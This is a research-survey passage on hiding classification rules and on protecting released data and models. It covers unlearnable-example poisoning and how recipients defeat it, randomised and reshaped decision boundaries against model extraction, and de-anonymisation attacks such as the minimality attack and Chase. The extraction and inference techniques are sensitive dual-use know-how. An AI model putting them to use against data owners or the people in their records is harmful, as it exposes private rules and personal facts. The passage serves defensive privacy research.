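These mechanisms also publish a few noisy statistics, but the card company wants to share records or a classifier. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) notes that attribute privacy applies to the process that generates the data and doesn't directly limit how often an attacker with access to a model guesses right. According to *QuanText* (2026), which proposes a defence for sharing text, existing defences against property inference mainly protect classifiers rather than released data.

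### No free lunch

In the example with four people, the noise grew as the assumptions became weaker. In 2011 Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that owners cannot avoid this trade-off, because no method can be very useful and also protect a secret from attackers with arbitrary background knowledge. Researchers call this the "no free lunch" result.

A useful release must allow a recipient to tell some tables apart. Suppose the recipient can distinguish a table with 400 approvals in 1,000 applications from one with 600. Suppose also that an attacker knows from experience that lenders who always refuse people with an earlier default approve about 400 in 1,000, while other lenders approve about 600. The attacker can then learn from the release which kind of lender the card company is, even if the company published only its approval count with differentially private noise.

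The same argument applies to any other secret that could be true of one table and false of the other. To be safe from every attacker, the company would have to publish results that are almost equally likely for any two tables. For a count of 1,000 applications with ε at 1, this requires noise with a scale of 1,000.

Although the definition of differential privacy does not mention the attacker's beliefs, Kifer and Machanavajjhala show that, when it is read as a limit on what an attacker can learn about a person, the limit applies to attackers who believe that the records are independent. An attacker who knows of links between records can learn more about a person than the limit set by ε.

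The attacker in the proof knows exactly how the secret relates to the published figure. A given home-loan company may not know this, so the result does not mean that every real attacker will succeed. Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that owners need to distinguish realistic attackers from the worst imaginable ones. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) similarly concludes that any even minimally useful system for advertising statistics reveals something new about its audience, so the practical question is how to control what it reveals.

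A table altered to hide a rule is also a release, so the result applies to it too. Chen and Ohrimenko point out that such hiding methods offer no privacy guarantee. Even a hiding failure of zero does not limit what someone with outside knowledge could infer from the harmless rules that remain. The card company can ask a single home-loan company what it already knows about lending, but if it puts the table on the internet, it can't realistically list the beliefs of everyone who might download it.

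## Altering training data for neural networks, 2014 to 2026

Owners of pictures and of neural networks also alter training data, but rarely to hide one chosen rule. Some want to publish pictures without letting anyone train a useful classifier on them, so they target everything a program could learn from the data. Others keep their data private and sell answers from a trained classifier. To make the classifier expensive to copy, they train it so that its decision boundary is harder to trace, without changing the rules it applies to ordinary customers.

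### Pictures with nothing to learn

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) considers people who post photographs of themselves but don't want a company to train a face recogniser on those pictures. The owner can change each picture once, before publishing it, and has no control over it afterwards. The change must be invisible. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and Huang and colleagues normally changed each value by at most 8.

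A tiny change to the training data can stop a program from learning, much as a serial number could mislead ID3. Suppose the card company gives odd numbers to the approved applications and even numbers to the refused ones. ID3 then builds a tree with a single test, whether the number is odd, which classifies all ten applicants correctly. If new applicants' numbers are unrelated to their outcomes, the tree classifies only about half of them correctly. But if a recipient deletes the numbers, ID3 builds the original tree again.

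A neural network learns by lowering its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are on the training data. A picture whose loss is already close to zero hardly changes the network any more. Huang and colleagues looked for the noise that brings the loss close to zero, which they called error-minimising noise. If x is a picture, y its class, δ the noise, ε the limit on the noise, θ the network's weights and L the loss, the owner solves

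min over θ of the average over all pictures of [ min over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner level finds the best noise for the current network, and the outer level finds the best network for the current noise. The owner alternates between them:

1. Train a network of the owner's own for a few steps on the noisy pictures.
2. For each picture, move every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any value that has gone beyond the limit. Repeat this a set number of times.
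3. Return to the first step until the network's error rate on the noisy pictures falls below a chosen value.

The network must be trained for only a few steps, because both levels of the optimization lower the same loss. A fully trained network would already have a low loss from the real content of the pictures, so the noise could lower it only slightly further.

The owner can make separate noise for each picture or one pattern for a whole class. A shared pattern works like the odd and even numbers, because the network can learn the pattern instead of the pictures. The table shows how accurately ResNet-18, a common image network, classified clean test pictures after training on clean pictures and after training on noisy ones.

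| Pictures | Classes | Separate noise for each picture | One pattern for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 96.0% → 8.2% | 96.0% → 9.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.8% → 19.9% | 95.0% → 16.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 71.0% → 14.8% | 70.5% → 4.0% |
| Larger photographs (part of ImageNet) | 100 | 60.4% → 12.2% | 76.5% → 2.7% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 10 per cent with ten classes and 1 per cent with a hundred. The owner had also used ResNet-18 to make the noise, but the protection carried over to three other networks, the most accurate of which reached only 29 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adding the same random noise to every example in a class also stopped the network from learning, but a recipient could get around it by ending training early, at about the fifteenth pass through the data. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy below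 23 per cent throughout training.

These results depend on the owner controlling nearly all the data. When Huang and colleagues protected four-fifths of CIFAR-10 with separate noise, a network trained on everything reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.3 per cent for one trained on the clean fifth alone. The protected pictures added little, as intended, but the recipient could do well without them. A home-loan company with its own customer records would be in the same position.

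An experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to rule hiding. They added noise only to the bird images in CIFAR-10. When every bird image carried the same noise pattern, the trained network misclassified almost all clean birds but still recognised the other nine classes. The noise therefore hid the rules that end in "bird" and little else. The data owner can't use this method to hide just one rule for a class, such as "if employed and an earlier default, then refused", while leaving the other rules for refusal learnable.

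Altering one's own records does not hide a pattern that other people's records also contain. In a test with faces, the data owner altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a training set. The resulting network recognised those 50 in 16 per cent of clean photographs, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. But it was still good at deciding whether two photographs of people in this group showed the same person, because it had learned how to compare faces from the other 10,525.

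### How recipients regained the accuracy

Huang and colleagues already knew that adversarial training weakened the protection. Recipients who trained on randomly altered copies of the CIFAR-10 pictures, a routine step called data augmentation, reached at most 58.5 per cent accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 79 per cent, even against slightly stronger noise.

In adversarial training, the recipient repeatedly finds the small change to each picture that raises the loss most, and trains the network on the changed picture. This undoes the owner's work for a simple reason. Let x′ be the published picture, which differs from the clean picture x by at most ε, and let r be the largest change the recipient considers. If r is at least ε, then

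L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ρ, with |ρ| ≤ r, of L(f(x′ + ρ), y)

because the clean picture is one of the changed pictures on the right-hand side. A network that has a low loss on the worst of them must also have a low loss on the clean one, which the recipient has never seen. The method has a price, since 79 per cent is well short of the 95 per cent that clean data give, and searching for the worst change makes training slower.

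*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) answered with noise designed for such recipients. The owner adds a third level to the calculation and chooses the noise that minimises the loss after the recipient's worst change:

min over θ, min over δ, max over ρ, of L(f(x + δ + ρ), y)

According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this noise and a later version of it work only while the recipient's limit is less than half the owner's. If the owner uses the usual limit of 8, a recipient who allows changes of 4 or more defeats both. Another kind of noise disrupts adversarial training with large limits but fails against small limits and ordinary training. A recipient with a few clean pictures can try several limits and keep the network that classifies those pictures best.

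Recipients can also clean the pictures before training, for example with JPEG compression, which discards detail that people hardly notice. The owner has to hide the noise in that same kind of detail. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) compares three cleaning methods that target the noise more directly, using CIFAR-10. One rebuilds each picture with a network that can pass on only a limited amount of information. Another detects protected pictures and purifies them. The third removes the patterns that a simple linear classifier finds most useful.

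| Noise in the published pictures | Accuracy after rebuilding | After detection and purifying | After removing linear patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |
| error-minimising noise | 91.4% | 88.0% | 65.2% |
| noise that a linear classifier can separate by class | 91.2% | 64.3% | 88.0% |
| noise in which each pixel depends on its neighbours | 91.8% | 80.2% | 13.0% |
| a single altered pixel | 89.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% |
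| the paper's own noise, FUSE | 12.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |

Rebuilding is a restoration attack that recovers nearly everything the 2021 noise hid. Unlike any older kind of noise, FUSE withstands all three cleaning methods, probably because it spreads its noise over both coarse and fine detail. However, these methods date from 2023 and 2024, so nobody designed them to remove FUSE. The older kinds of noise also looked strong until someone studied how to remove them.

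That sequence matters more here than in most areas of security, because the owner can't update a picture that others have already downloaded. Protection added to a photograph in 2021 had to withstand every cleaning method invented later, because a recipient needed only one that worked.

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), introduces a certificate that gives a proven upper limit on a classifier's accuracy on clean data. The limit holds only if the classifier's weights are close to those of a reference classifier trained on the altered data. A recipient who trains in an unusual way may end up with weights that the certificate doesn't cover, whereas differential privacy's guarantee holds however the recipient trains.

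*When Priors Backfire* (2026) examines the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining, in which a network first trains on other pictures. Many people train image classifiers this way. A pretrained network can already describe a picture in useful ways, so it depends less on the shortcut that the noise provides. The face test had shown the same effect on a small scale, when the network compared protected faces using what it had learned from other people's faces.

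Researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of data, such as video and music, but it does not suit a table of customers. The owner of a photograph can shift thousands of colour values slightly without anyone noticing. The methods for hiding a leaf of a decision tree work with yes-or-no attributes, where the smallest possible change reverses a value, such as recording an employed applicant as unemployed.

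### Random boundaries

Even if an owner releases only a classifier's answers, an attacker can trace the boundary of a fixed classifier by repeatedly halving an interval, as Lowd and Meek showed, because the classifier gives the same answer each time. In *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) proposed making the boundary random. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training records of each class. In the randomised form, the owner learns a range of such boundaries and uses one drawn at random.

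In the earlier linear example, the card company approved an applicant if salary minus twice the debt was above 12, with both in thousands. Suppose it now picks the weight of debt at random for each query, with 1.5, 2 and 2.5 equally likely. An applicant with a debt of 5 then needs a salary above 19.5, 22 or 24.5, depending on the weight picked.

| Salary, with a debt of 5 | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
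| below 19.5 | 0 |
| between 19.5 and 22 | 1/3 |
| between 22 and 24.5 | 2/3 |
| above 24.5 | 1 |

A wrong answer makes a halving search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and the search can't recover from this. It may therefore stop anywhere between 19.5 and 24.5. The attacker's next step, finding the weight of debt, is useless when the boundary is uncertain by several units of salary.

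The attacker can overcome the randomness by asking about each applicant 100 times and taking the majority answer. It then mistakes a two-thirds chance of approval for a one-third chance less than once in a thousand tries. A search of 20 steps takes 2,000 queries instead of 20, but it still finds the middle boundary, at 22. The company could give the same applicant the same answer every time, but the attacker would then ask about 100 almost identical applicants instead.

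Randomisation also makes the service less consistent, since two applicants with a salary of 23 and a debt of 5 may get opposite decisions. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) found that defences of this type, whose answers vary with the query, better resisted existing attacks that generate their own queries. It also concluded that owners may have to give up accuracy to prevent copying. Chen and others later reported that randomised support vector machines offered better resistance with high accuracy, especially when no boundary separates the classes perfectly. Both findings are plausible. Where the classes overlap, any fixed boundary is often wrong near the border, so moving it does little further harm to accuracy.

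Zheng and colleagues limited the damage by adding randomness only to answers close to the decision boundary, with a guarantee adapted from differential privacy. But *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) points out that in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, the extraction rate could approach 90 per cent when the attacker made many queries. This would be expected if repetition averages out the noise.

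*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that predict costs or rewards and then choose the best action, such as which short video to recommend. The owner sometimes returns a different action when a case is close to the border between two actions. The paper proves an upper limit on the owner's loss and a lower limit on certain attackers' prediction error. In its experiments, the defence raised the error of attackers' copies at the numbers of queries tested. The paper leaves to future work attackers who explicitly model the defence and so would know to average.

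### Extra classes and narrow regions

An owner can also make the boundary more complicated rather than blur it, as Gong and colleagues did in *Beowulf: Mitigating Model Extraction Attacks Via Reshaping Decision Regions* (2024). According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the owner adds adversarial dummy classes, which mean nothing to any customer, during training. The network has to set aside regions of the input space for the invented examples of these classes, which reshapes the boundaries of the real classes. A copy trained on the network's answers then agrees less with the original.

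Beowulf uses a form of record augmentation to change the shape of the whole classifier, whereas Kalles and colleagues wanted their added records to leave the rest of a decision tree as it was.

Complicated regions hinder a copier because a region that no query reaches leaves no trace in the answers. If a region takes up a share v of the input space, n random queries all miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. To be 99 per cent sure of hitting it, the copier needs

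n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − v), or about 4.6 / v

Suppose each attribute has 128 possible values and a region is only two values wide in every direction.

| Attributes | Share of the input space | Queries for a 99 per cent chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 2 | 1/4,096 | about 19,000 |
| 3 | 1/262,144 | about 1.2 million |

A single query that lands in the region reveals only that it exists, and the copier must then trace its edges. Binary search doesn't help much in finding such regions either, because it converges on one border without revealing any others it skipped. A picture has thousands of attributes, so a copier can't feasibly search the input space evenly.

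Copiers therefore concentrate their queries near the decision boundary. Experiments in *CITED* (2026), which deals with networks for linked data such as social networks, confirm that a copier has to query there to get a better copy. Ordinary users mostly ask about inputs that the model classifies easily, so an owner can reshape the boundary without annoying them if the dummy regions lie where their inputs seldom fall.

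Placing the dummy classes in narrow regions that no real input enters also limits the protection. A copier who only wants correct predictions for real inputs does not need to reproduce those regions, and the dummy classes harm a copy only if the copier trains on inputs that land in them. That is likely for an attacker who queries the model with random or artificial inputs, but much less likely for one who already has realistic data and needs only the labels.

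Owners use adversarial training to make a classifier resist manipulated inputs, but it also changes the boundary's shape, pushing it away from the training examples and tending to smooth it. According to the 2026 survey, adversarial training may make copying more effective, and defences against one threat can weaken a model against another. For example, an owner who trains a spam filter to catch disguised messages might make the filter easier to copy.

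Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *A new model stealing defense based on DNN retraining for decision boundary*, also retrain a network to protect its decision boundary. They argue that most earlier defences look for unusual queries, but attackers who trace the boundary often escape notice by imitating ordinary ones. Other defences, such as *MODELGUARD* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), leave the trained network unchanged and alter only its answers.

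### Queries that no customer would send

Many recent defences assume that someone trying to copy a model will send it different kinds of inputs from those a customer sends. A copier without suitable data may use unrelated images, or a program that generates inputs for which the outputs of the copy and the original differ most. The owner therefore trains the model to respond normally to familiar inputs and unhelpfully to unfamiliar ones.

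*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with several exits, so a query can get its answer from an early layer without passing through the later ones. Training uses separate objectives for familiar and unfamiliar queries. Early layers hold less of what the network has learned, so an unfamiliar query answered there gets a less informative answer. Because queries exit at different depths, the network's structure is also harder to guess.

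*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) takes a similar approach for graph data. The owner adjusts the defence using an extra set of unfamiliar inputs, which need not match those the attacker will use. The defence is meant to keep the model accurate for real users, reveal as little as possible to copiers, and avoid slow calculations for each query. The paper states its assumption that attackers' queries are likely to differ from the private data.

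This assumption looks weak for the card company. The home-loan company has thousands of genuine applicants, with salaries and debts much like those of the card company's customers. It can send their details to the card company and train a copy on the answers, and no exit or dummy class could single out those queries without also worsening the service for real customers. *ADS-C* (2026) makes a related criticism of systems that watch for suspicious queries, calling their reliance on unfamiliar inputs futile against some attackers.

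*ADS-C* also argues against building defences into the weights because the owner must retrain the model with the original data, which may be undesirable or impossible for a large model already in use. Altering the model's answers avoids retraining, but an attacker can train a program to reverse the alteration if it is a fixed function of the input. The 2026 survey rates defensive training as partly effective against copying and other attacks. The drawbacks it lists include heavy computation and possible losses of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

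### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence against standard attacks gives little indication of how well it resists an attacker who has read the paper describing it. Two attacks from 2026 show how much the results can differ.

TrainToDefend protects a network's exact weights against the cryptographic attacks that sort bends by neuron. It changes the training objective to give neurons similar weights, which makes one neuron's bends easy to confuse with another's. It needs no extra protection once the network is in use, and researchers regarded it as the first and only effective defence against such attacks.

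In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* described an attack that overcomes this defense. The attacker knows that the neurons resemble one another and adjusts the sorting step to allow for it. The attacker sees the network's complete numerical output but has no access to the weights, the training data or the values inside the network. According to the paper, rounding the output does not generally prevent this kind of extraction.

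The other attack targets dummy classes used to defend against manipulated inputs rather than copying. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines networks whose extra classes act as a "safe sink" for such inputs. It finds that these defences exploit a weakness in the usual tests, and it presents an attack that takes the extra classes into account. This suggests what a copier could try against Beowulf, though it doesn't prove that Beowulf fails, because a copier has a different goal from someone who wants a single wrong answer. A copier can discard answers with the dummy label if the service reveals it. If the service replaces it with a real label, the copier can favour queries that resemble genuine inputs and so avoid most of the dummy regions.

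Even a classifier that nobody could copy would reveal individual rules. The card company's model has to treat real applicants correctly to be useful, so if the company's rule is to refuse people with a job and an earlier default, the model has to refuse them. The home-loan company can query the model about 30 ordinary applicants who fit that description, and its queries will look exactly like a customer's. If the model refused fewer than 90 per cent of such people, the chance of 30 refusals in a row would be below 4.3 per cent, so 30 queries can confirm a suspected rule.

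## What hiding a rule costs and what an attacker can still learn

The card company can stop the home-loan company from using 30 ordinary queries to confirm the rule only if its own model no longer refuses employed applicants with an earlier default. The model then misclassifies the applicants whom the rule classified correctly, so the loss of accuracy depends on how many cases the rule covers and how often it is right.

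### The price in accuracy

Suppose a rule covers a share m of all cases and is right in a share q of them. A model that follows the rule earns mq of its accuracy from those cases. If there are two classes and the model predicts the other one instead, it earns m(1 − q). As long as nothing changes elsewhere, the loss is

mq − m(1 − q) = m(2q − 1)

| Rule | Share covered (m) | Share right (q) | Loss |
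|---|---|---|---|
| The leaf of nine positives in 1,000 records | 0.9% | 100% | 0.9 points |
| "If employed and an earlier default, then refused" (ten applications) | 10% | 100% | 10 points |
| "If not employed, then refused" (ten applications) | 40% | 75% | 20 points |
| A rule that covers a third of cases | 33.3% | 90% | 26.7 points |
| A weak rule that covers a third of cases | 33.3% | 55% | 3.3 points |

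The second row matches the drop from 90 to 80 per cent in the first section. The 2020 heart-scan test also fits, since one extra error in 187 records lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. Hiding a rule therefore loses little accuracy if the rule is rare or barely better than a coin toss, though a rule that weak contains little information to hide.

As with rebuilt data, the loss of accuracy appears only in tests on the true records. After Feretzakis and colleagues change the nine positives to negatives, a model trained on the altered table seems to get all nine right when it is tested against the altered labels.

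A loss well below m(2q − 1) can mean that the recipient's model still follows the hidden rule in some or all cases. If the model still predicts the original class for a share r of the rule's cases, chosen without regard to whether the rule is right about them, the loss is only (1 − r) × m(2q − 1). A loss of zero can therefore mean that r is 1, so the model still follows the rule even though it no longer appears in the printed list. This happened in the worked example by Kalyani and colleagues, where the new tree put the one record behind the sensitive rule in the same class as before.

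### The dispute over anonymised data

Researchers had a similar argument about anonymised records. In *The Cost of Privacy*, Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) examined methods that blur attributes such as age, sex and race, which an outsider might use to recognise someone. K-anonymity requires at least k records to share each combination of those attributes, and ℓ-diversity also requires the records that share a combination to contain a variety of sensitive values. Brickell and Shmatikov asked whether either method was better than simply deleting the identifying attributes or the sensitive one.

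The experiment used 45,222 US census records, with occupation as the secret. In the original table, knowing someone's age, sex and race improved an attacker's accuracy in guessing their occupation by 10.3 percentage points. Putting the records into groups of at least 1,000 reduced this gain only to 8.9 points. Requiring more diverse occupations within each group reduced it to 4.0 points and eventually to zero, but by then the method had completely blurred the identifying attributes.

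A researcher could predict marital status with 69.5 per cent accuracy from the full table and 69.3 per cent with occupation deleted. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that even a small gain in privacy removes nearly all of the data's usefulness for data mining. In this test, however, seeing occupations improved the researcher's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so no method could have looked useful by this measure.

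One of their proofs applies to decision trees. Suppose the share of each sensitive value in every group stays close to its share in the whole table, so that the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares always has an absolute value below δ. Then the information gain from the identifying attributes, taken together, is also below δ, and a tree-growing program that uses only those attributes has almost nothing to split on. Most rule-hiding methods lack this kind of guarantee, but meeting this condition removes every rule that leads from those attributes to the sensitive value, not just one.

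Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The researcher in the experiment already had other attributes and the attacker did not, so the attacker was bound to gain more from the release. They also argued that privacy and usefulness are different in kind. Records revealing that half the people near a small town get cancer can prompt a search for the cause, which benefits everyone, while records revealing that one particular person has a 50 per cent chance of cancer harm that person and teach researchers nothing.

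Li and Li therefore compared the largest privacy loss for any individual with the average error about groups that made up at least 5 per cent of the records. An owner can plot both measures for each version of the data and choose an acceptable compromise. Li and Li agreed, though, that protecting the sensitive attribute limits how well anyone can predict it.

Li and Li's reply is a good defence of anonymisation, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to hide a rule. The fact about the town is a rule that holds across many records, which Li and Li count as a benefit but the owner might want to keep secret. For the cases a sensitive rule covers, an accurate prediction is itself a leak, and m(2q − 1) is the accuracy lost by preventing it. This loss is limited to those cases, so Brickell and Shmatikov's pessimism about the whole table doesn't necessarily apply to a leaf of nine.

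### Attackers who send queries

The leaf of nine lies below five yes-or-no tests. How well it stays hidden depends on what the attacker has besides the sanitised data.

The weakest attacker can only query a model trained on the sanitised table. The original classes of the nine records can influence that model only through the table, so even an exact copy of the model contains only the sanitised rules. This holds even if the attacker traces paths or collects counterfactual explanations.

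An attacker can still learn something from confidence values if the owner uses Local Distortion Hiding, because that method leaves the classes unchanged. The merged leaf then contains the nine positives and at most 37 negatives, since the node above it has no more than that. If the service reports confidence, an attacker would learn that about a fifth or more of the cases in that leaf are positive, though not which ones.

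A second attacker can also query the owner's original model. This can easily happen if the card company releases sanitised records but keeps using its old model to judge applications. The attacker trains a model on the released table, sends the same cases to both models and looks for cases where their answers differ. A rule with five yes-or-no tests covers 1/32 of all possible combinations of attributes, so 95 random queries have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement.

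If hiding the leaf changed nothing else, the two models disagree exactly when a case meets all five conditions. Their disagreement therefore behaves like a classifier with a single rule, which the attacker can then recover with Lowd and Meek's attack by reversing one attribute at a time. With 20 attributes, this takes 20 more queries to each model. About 115 queries are enough to recover the whole hidden rule.

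Side effects of hiding the rule would add other disagreements between the sanitised model and the company's decisions, and the attacker would have to work out which one came from the hidden rule. A change in the tree's shape alone would not confuse the attacker, because the tree would still give the same answers. To stop this attacker, the company must use the sanitised model for its own decisions too and accept the loss of accuracy.

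### An attacker with true records

The third attacker has some unaltered records from the same source. A random record falls outside the leaf with probability 0.991, so n records all fall outside it with probability 0.991ⁿ. With about 330 records, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of having at least one from the leaf, and will have three on average.

A single positive record where the sanitised model predicts a negative could be an error, but several are more informative. If the neighbouring leaf has the full 37 negatives, about 15 of the attacker's 330 records fall in the merged leaf, three positive and twelve negative. An irrelevant attribute that is true half the time has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of separating those two groups perfectly. The attribute that the owner removed always separates them, so it should stand out even among dozens of candidates.

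The number of true records an attacker needs is roughly 3/m, while the cost of hiding a rule that is always right is m.

| Share of cases covered | Accuracy lost by hiding the rule | Records for a 95% chance of having one from the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.9 points | 332 |
| 5% | 5 points | 59 |
| 10% | 10 points | 29 |
| 33.3% | 33.3 points | 8 |

Hiding broad rules therefore reduces accuracy the most, and outsiders can rediscover them most easily. How easily a rule can be rediscovered also depends on what the class represents. If it is the card company's own decision, the home-loan company has to find people whom the card company has approved or refused. If it is a fact about the world, such as whether a patient has diabetes, another hospital's records will work just as well, so no single owner can keep the rule secret.

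### An attacker who knows the method

The fourth attacker has read the paper that describes the hiding method and looks for its traces in the released table. After the exact repair with linear equations, which doubles the table, the numbers of records in each class at the nodes above the hidden test are 116, 74, 274, 704, 1,082 and 918. All six are even, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times, and halving them gives the original counts.

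If the attacker can also pick out the invented records, they can find the path to the hidden test by subtraction. At the node just above the hidden test, halving the counts gives 58 positives and 37 negatives, while counting only the real records gives 49 and 46, so nine records must have changed class. The same difference of nine appears at every node on the path but not in the branches off it, so the attacker can follow the path down from the root.

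An attacker may also be able to pick out the invented records. The prototype by Kalles and colleagues divides them evenly at each remaining test, much as if it tossed a coin for every missing value, whereas real attributes tend to be correlated. Suppose two attributes agree in 95 per cent of real records but only half the invented ones, and half the table is invented. A record in which they disagree then has a 91 per cent probability of being invented. Using several such pairs would make the sorting more reliable, but it has to be very accurate, because errors in 5 per cent of the 190 records at that node would be enough to obscure a difference of nine. An owner who accepts approximate ratios also avoids the telltale doubling.

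The strong mode of Local Distortion Hiding, which sets every attribute off the path to "true", leaves a more obvious trace. In the pseudocode by Feretzakis and colleagues, the tested attribute seems to count as part of the path, so it keeps the value of the neighbouring leaf. If that value is "false", the attacker finds a group of identical records in which the only "false" attribute off the visible path is the one whose test the owner removed. The group still contains nine positives, so the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole rule.

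These traces exist because the owner changes only what it needs to. Wong, Fu and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in anonymisation in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (2007). In their example, a publisher wants at most half the people in any group to have HIV. Two men in a postal district were born in November 1930 and five in December. Both November men have HIV and none of the December men do, so the publisher merges the groups and releases seven records marked "November or December", two of them with HIV.

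An attacker who has a voter list with the men's birth dates reasons as follows:

1. Even if both HIV cases were in the December group, that would be two out of five, which is within the limit. That group can't be the reason for the merger.
2. The publisher merges groups only when one of them breaks the limit, so the November group must have broken it.
3. A group of two breaks a limit of one half only if both members have HIV.

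Without step 2, the attacker would put each man's chance of having HIV at 2/7, or 29 per cent, but with it the attacker can be certain that the two November men have HIV. Merging more groups would not prevent this, because the same reasoning would still apply.

Often the attacker learns less than this. In another example, groups of two, two and ten people have five HIV cases among them. The attacker considers only the 430 arrangements in which at least one of the small groups breaks the limit. Across these, a member of the first group has a 61.6 per cent chance of having HIV, compared with 36 per cent for a naive guess and a promised maximum of 50 per cent.

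Wong and colleagues also tried the attack on the census data with the limit set at one half. The attacker's average certainty about the people it exposed was about 90 per cent, and the calculation took under three minutes. To prevent the attack, they form groups of at least k records without looking at the sensitive values, so that a merger no longer indicates a problem. The publisher then alters the sensitive values in any group that still breaks the limit to match the proportions found in groups that don't. They report very little extra loss of information. Cormode, Li and colleagues later analysed the attack in detail in *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility* (2010), where they describe the early demonstrations as proofs of concept.

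Among the methods for protecting rules, the templates of Wang, Fung and Yu are the most obviously exposed to inference, because their algorithm keeps disclosing values until no remaining disclosure is both permitted and useful. In their bank example, with a limit of 50 per cent, "trader" stays suppressed. An attacker who knows the limit can suspect, correctly, that more than half the traders are discharged bankrupts. The attacker can't be certain, because the algorithm also leaves a value suppressed if disclosing it would be useless.

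The owner of a decision tree could hide some harmless leaves as decoys, but each decoy would reduce accuracy further. Nine decoys, each the same size as the leaf of nine, would leave the attacker with ten equally likely candidates and raise the total accuracy loss from 0.9 to 9 points.

### Filling in the blanks

If the owner blanks values instead of changing them, an attacker can try to restore them. Chang's restoration attack predicts one blanked attribute from the others. Chase, a method for completing databases with missing values, does this for every incomplete attribute at once. It learns rules from the visible values, fills in the values those rules predict, and repeats with the fuller table until it can add no new values.

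Raś, Gürdal and colleagues, in *Data Confidentiality versus Chase*, show how far such chains can reach. One record in their example has a secret value D and six visible values, A, B, C, E, F and G. The available rules create three problems for the owner:

- F alone predicts D, so the owner must hide F.
- B and C together predict D, and C also predicts B. C therefore leads to D by itself, and the owner must hide it too.
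- E and G together predict C, which leads to D again. The owner must hide one of these two as well.

Protecting one value meant hiding three of the other six. The algorithm finds the largest set of values that can safely stay visible. It starts with single values and adds more as long as no chain of inferences leads to the secret. It multiplies the confidences along each chain and, in this example, treats any result above 20 per cent as a leak, which is a strict threshold.

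Raś and colleagues tested it on 4,000 census records with ten attributes, divided into four tables. They hid all the incomes in one table and let the attacker learn 13 rules about income from the other three. To block every chain, the owner had to hide another 739 values, or 7.39 per cent of the table. The test didn't measure how many incomes Chase would have restored correctly, but it shows that an owner can't judge the danger from its own table alone, because the rules used to restore hidden values may come from other tables.

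Aggarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways to break such a chain. The first is to lower the confidence of the rules, which is a form of rule hiding. In their table of ten employees, the visible records support the rules "if a manager at salary level 5, then a university education" and "if a female manager, then married", each with a confidence of 67 per cent. An attacker can use these rules to recover one manager's education and another's marital status. Blanking a third manager's job title lowers both confidences to 50 per cent, below the limit of 60. The second way is to leave a rule intact and blank the value that makes it apply to the person at risk. This protects the person just as well, but anyone can still learn the rule.

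Chase directly threatens rule hiding that uses blanks or question marks. If the owner blanks the tested attribute in the nine records and the attacker restores eight of the values, the leaf reappears with eight records. If the owner uses false values instead, Chase has nothing to fill in. An attacker could adapt it by predicting every entry from the rest of its record and listing those that look wrong. This might expose changes made by the weak mode of Local Distortion Hiding, which alters one attribute and leaves the others as evidence. It would work less well against the strong mode, which overwrites most of that evidence.

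### What researchers have tested

The evidence for these attacks comes mostly from neighbouring problems.

| Attack | What researchers tested | How it applies to rule hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a tree through queries | Trees trained on unaltered data | By argument: a copy of a sanitised model contains only sanitised rules |
| Comparing the sanitised and original models | Only the query methods, on single models | By argument: the disagreements outline the hidden rule |
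| Checking against true records | No experiment | By arithmetic, if the records come from the same source |
| Minimality attack | Anonymised census records | By argument: a rule-hiding owner also makes as few changes as it can |
| Refilling blanks | Votes in Congress and census records | Directly for methods that leave blanks, by argument for false values |

No study published up to 2026 seems to attack classification rule hiding itself, although a little-known one may exist. The methods' designers have checked whether a learning program finds the rule again, but hiding a rule from such a program is much easier than hiding it from an attacker who knows the hiding algorithm. A harder test would take little work because Feretzakis and colleagues put both the original and altered versions of their heart-scan and chess files online. Anyone could try to find the hidden rules in the altered files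 and then check the answers against the originals.
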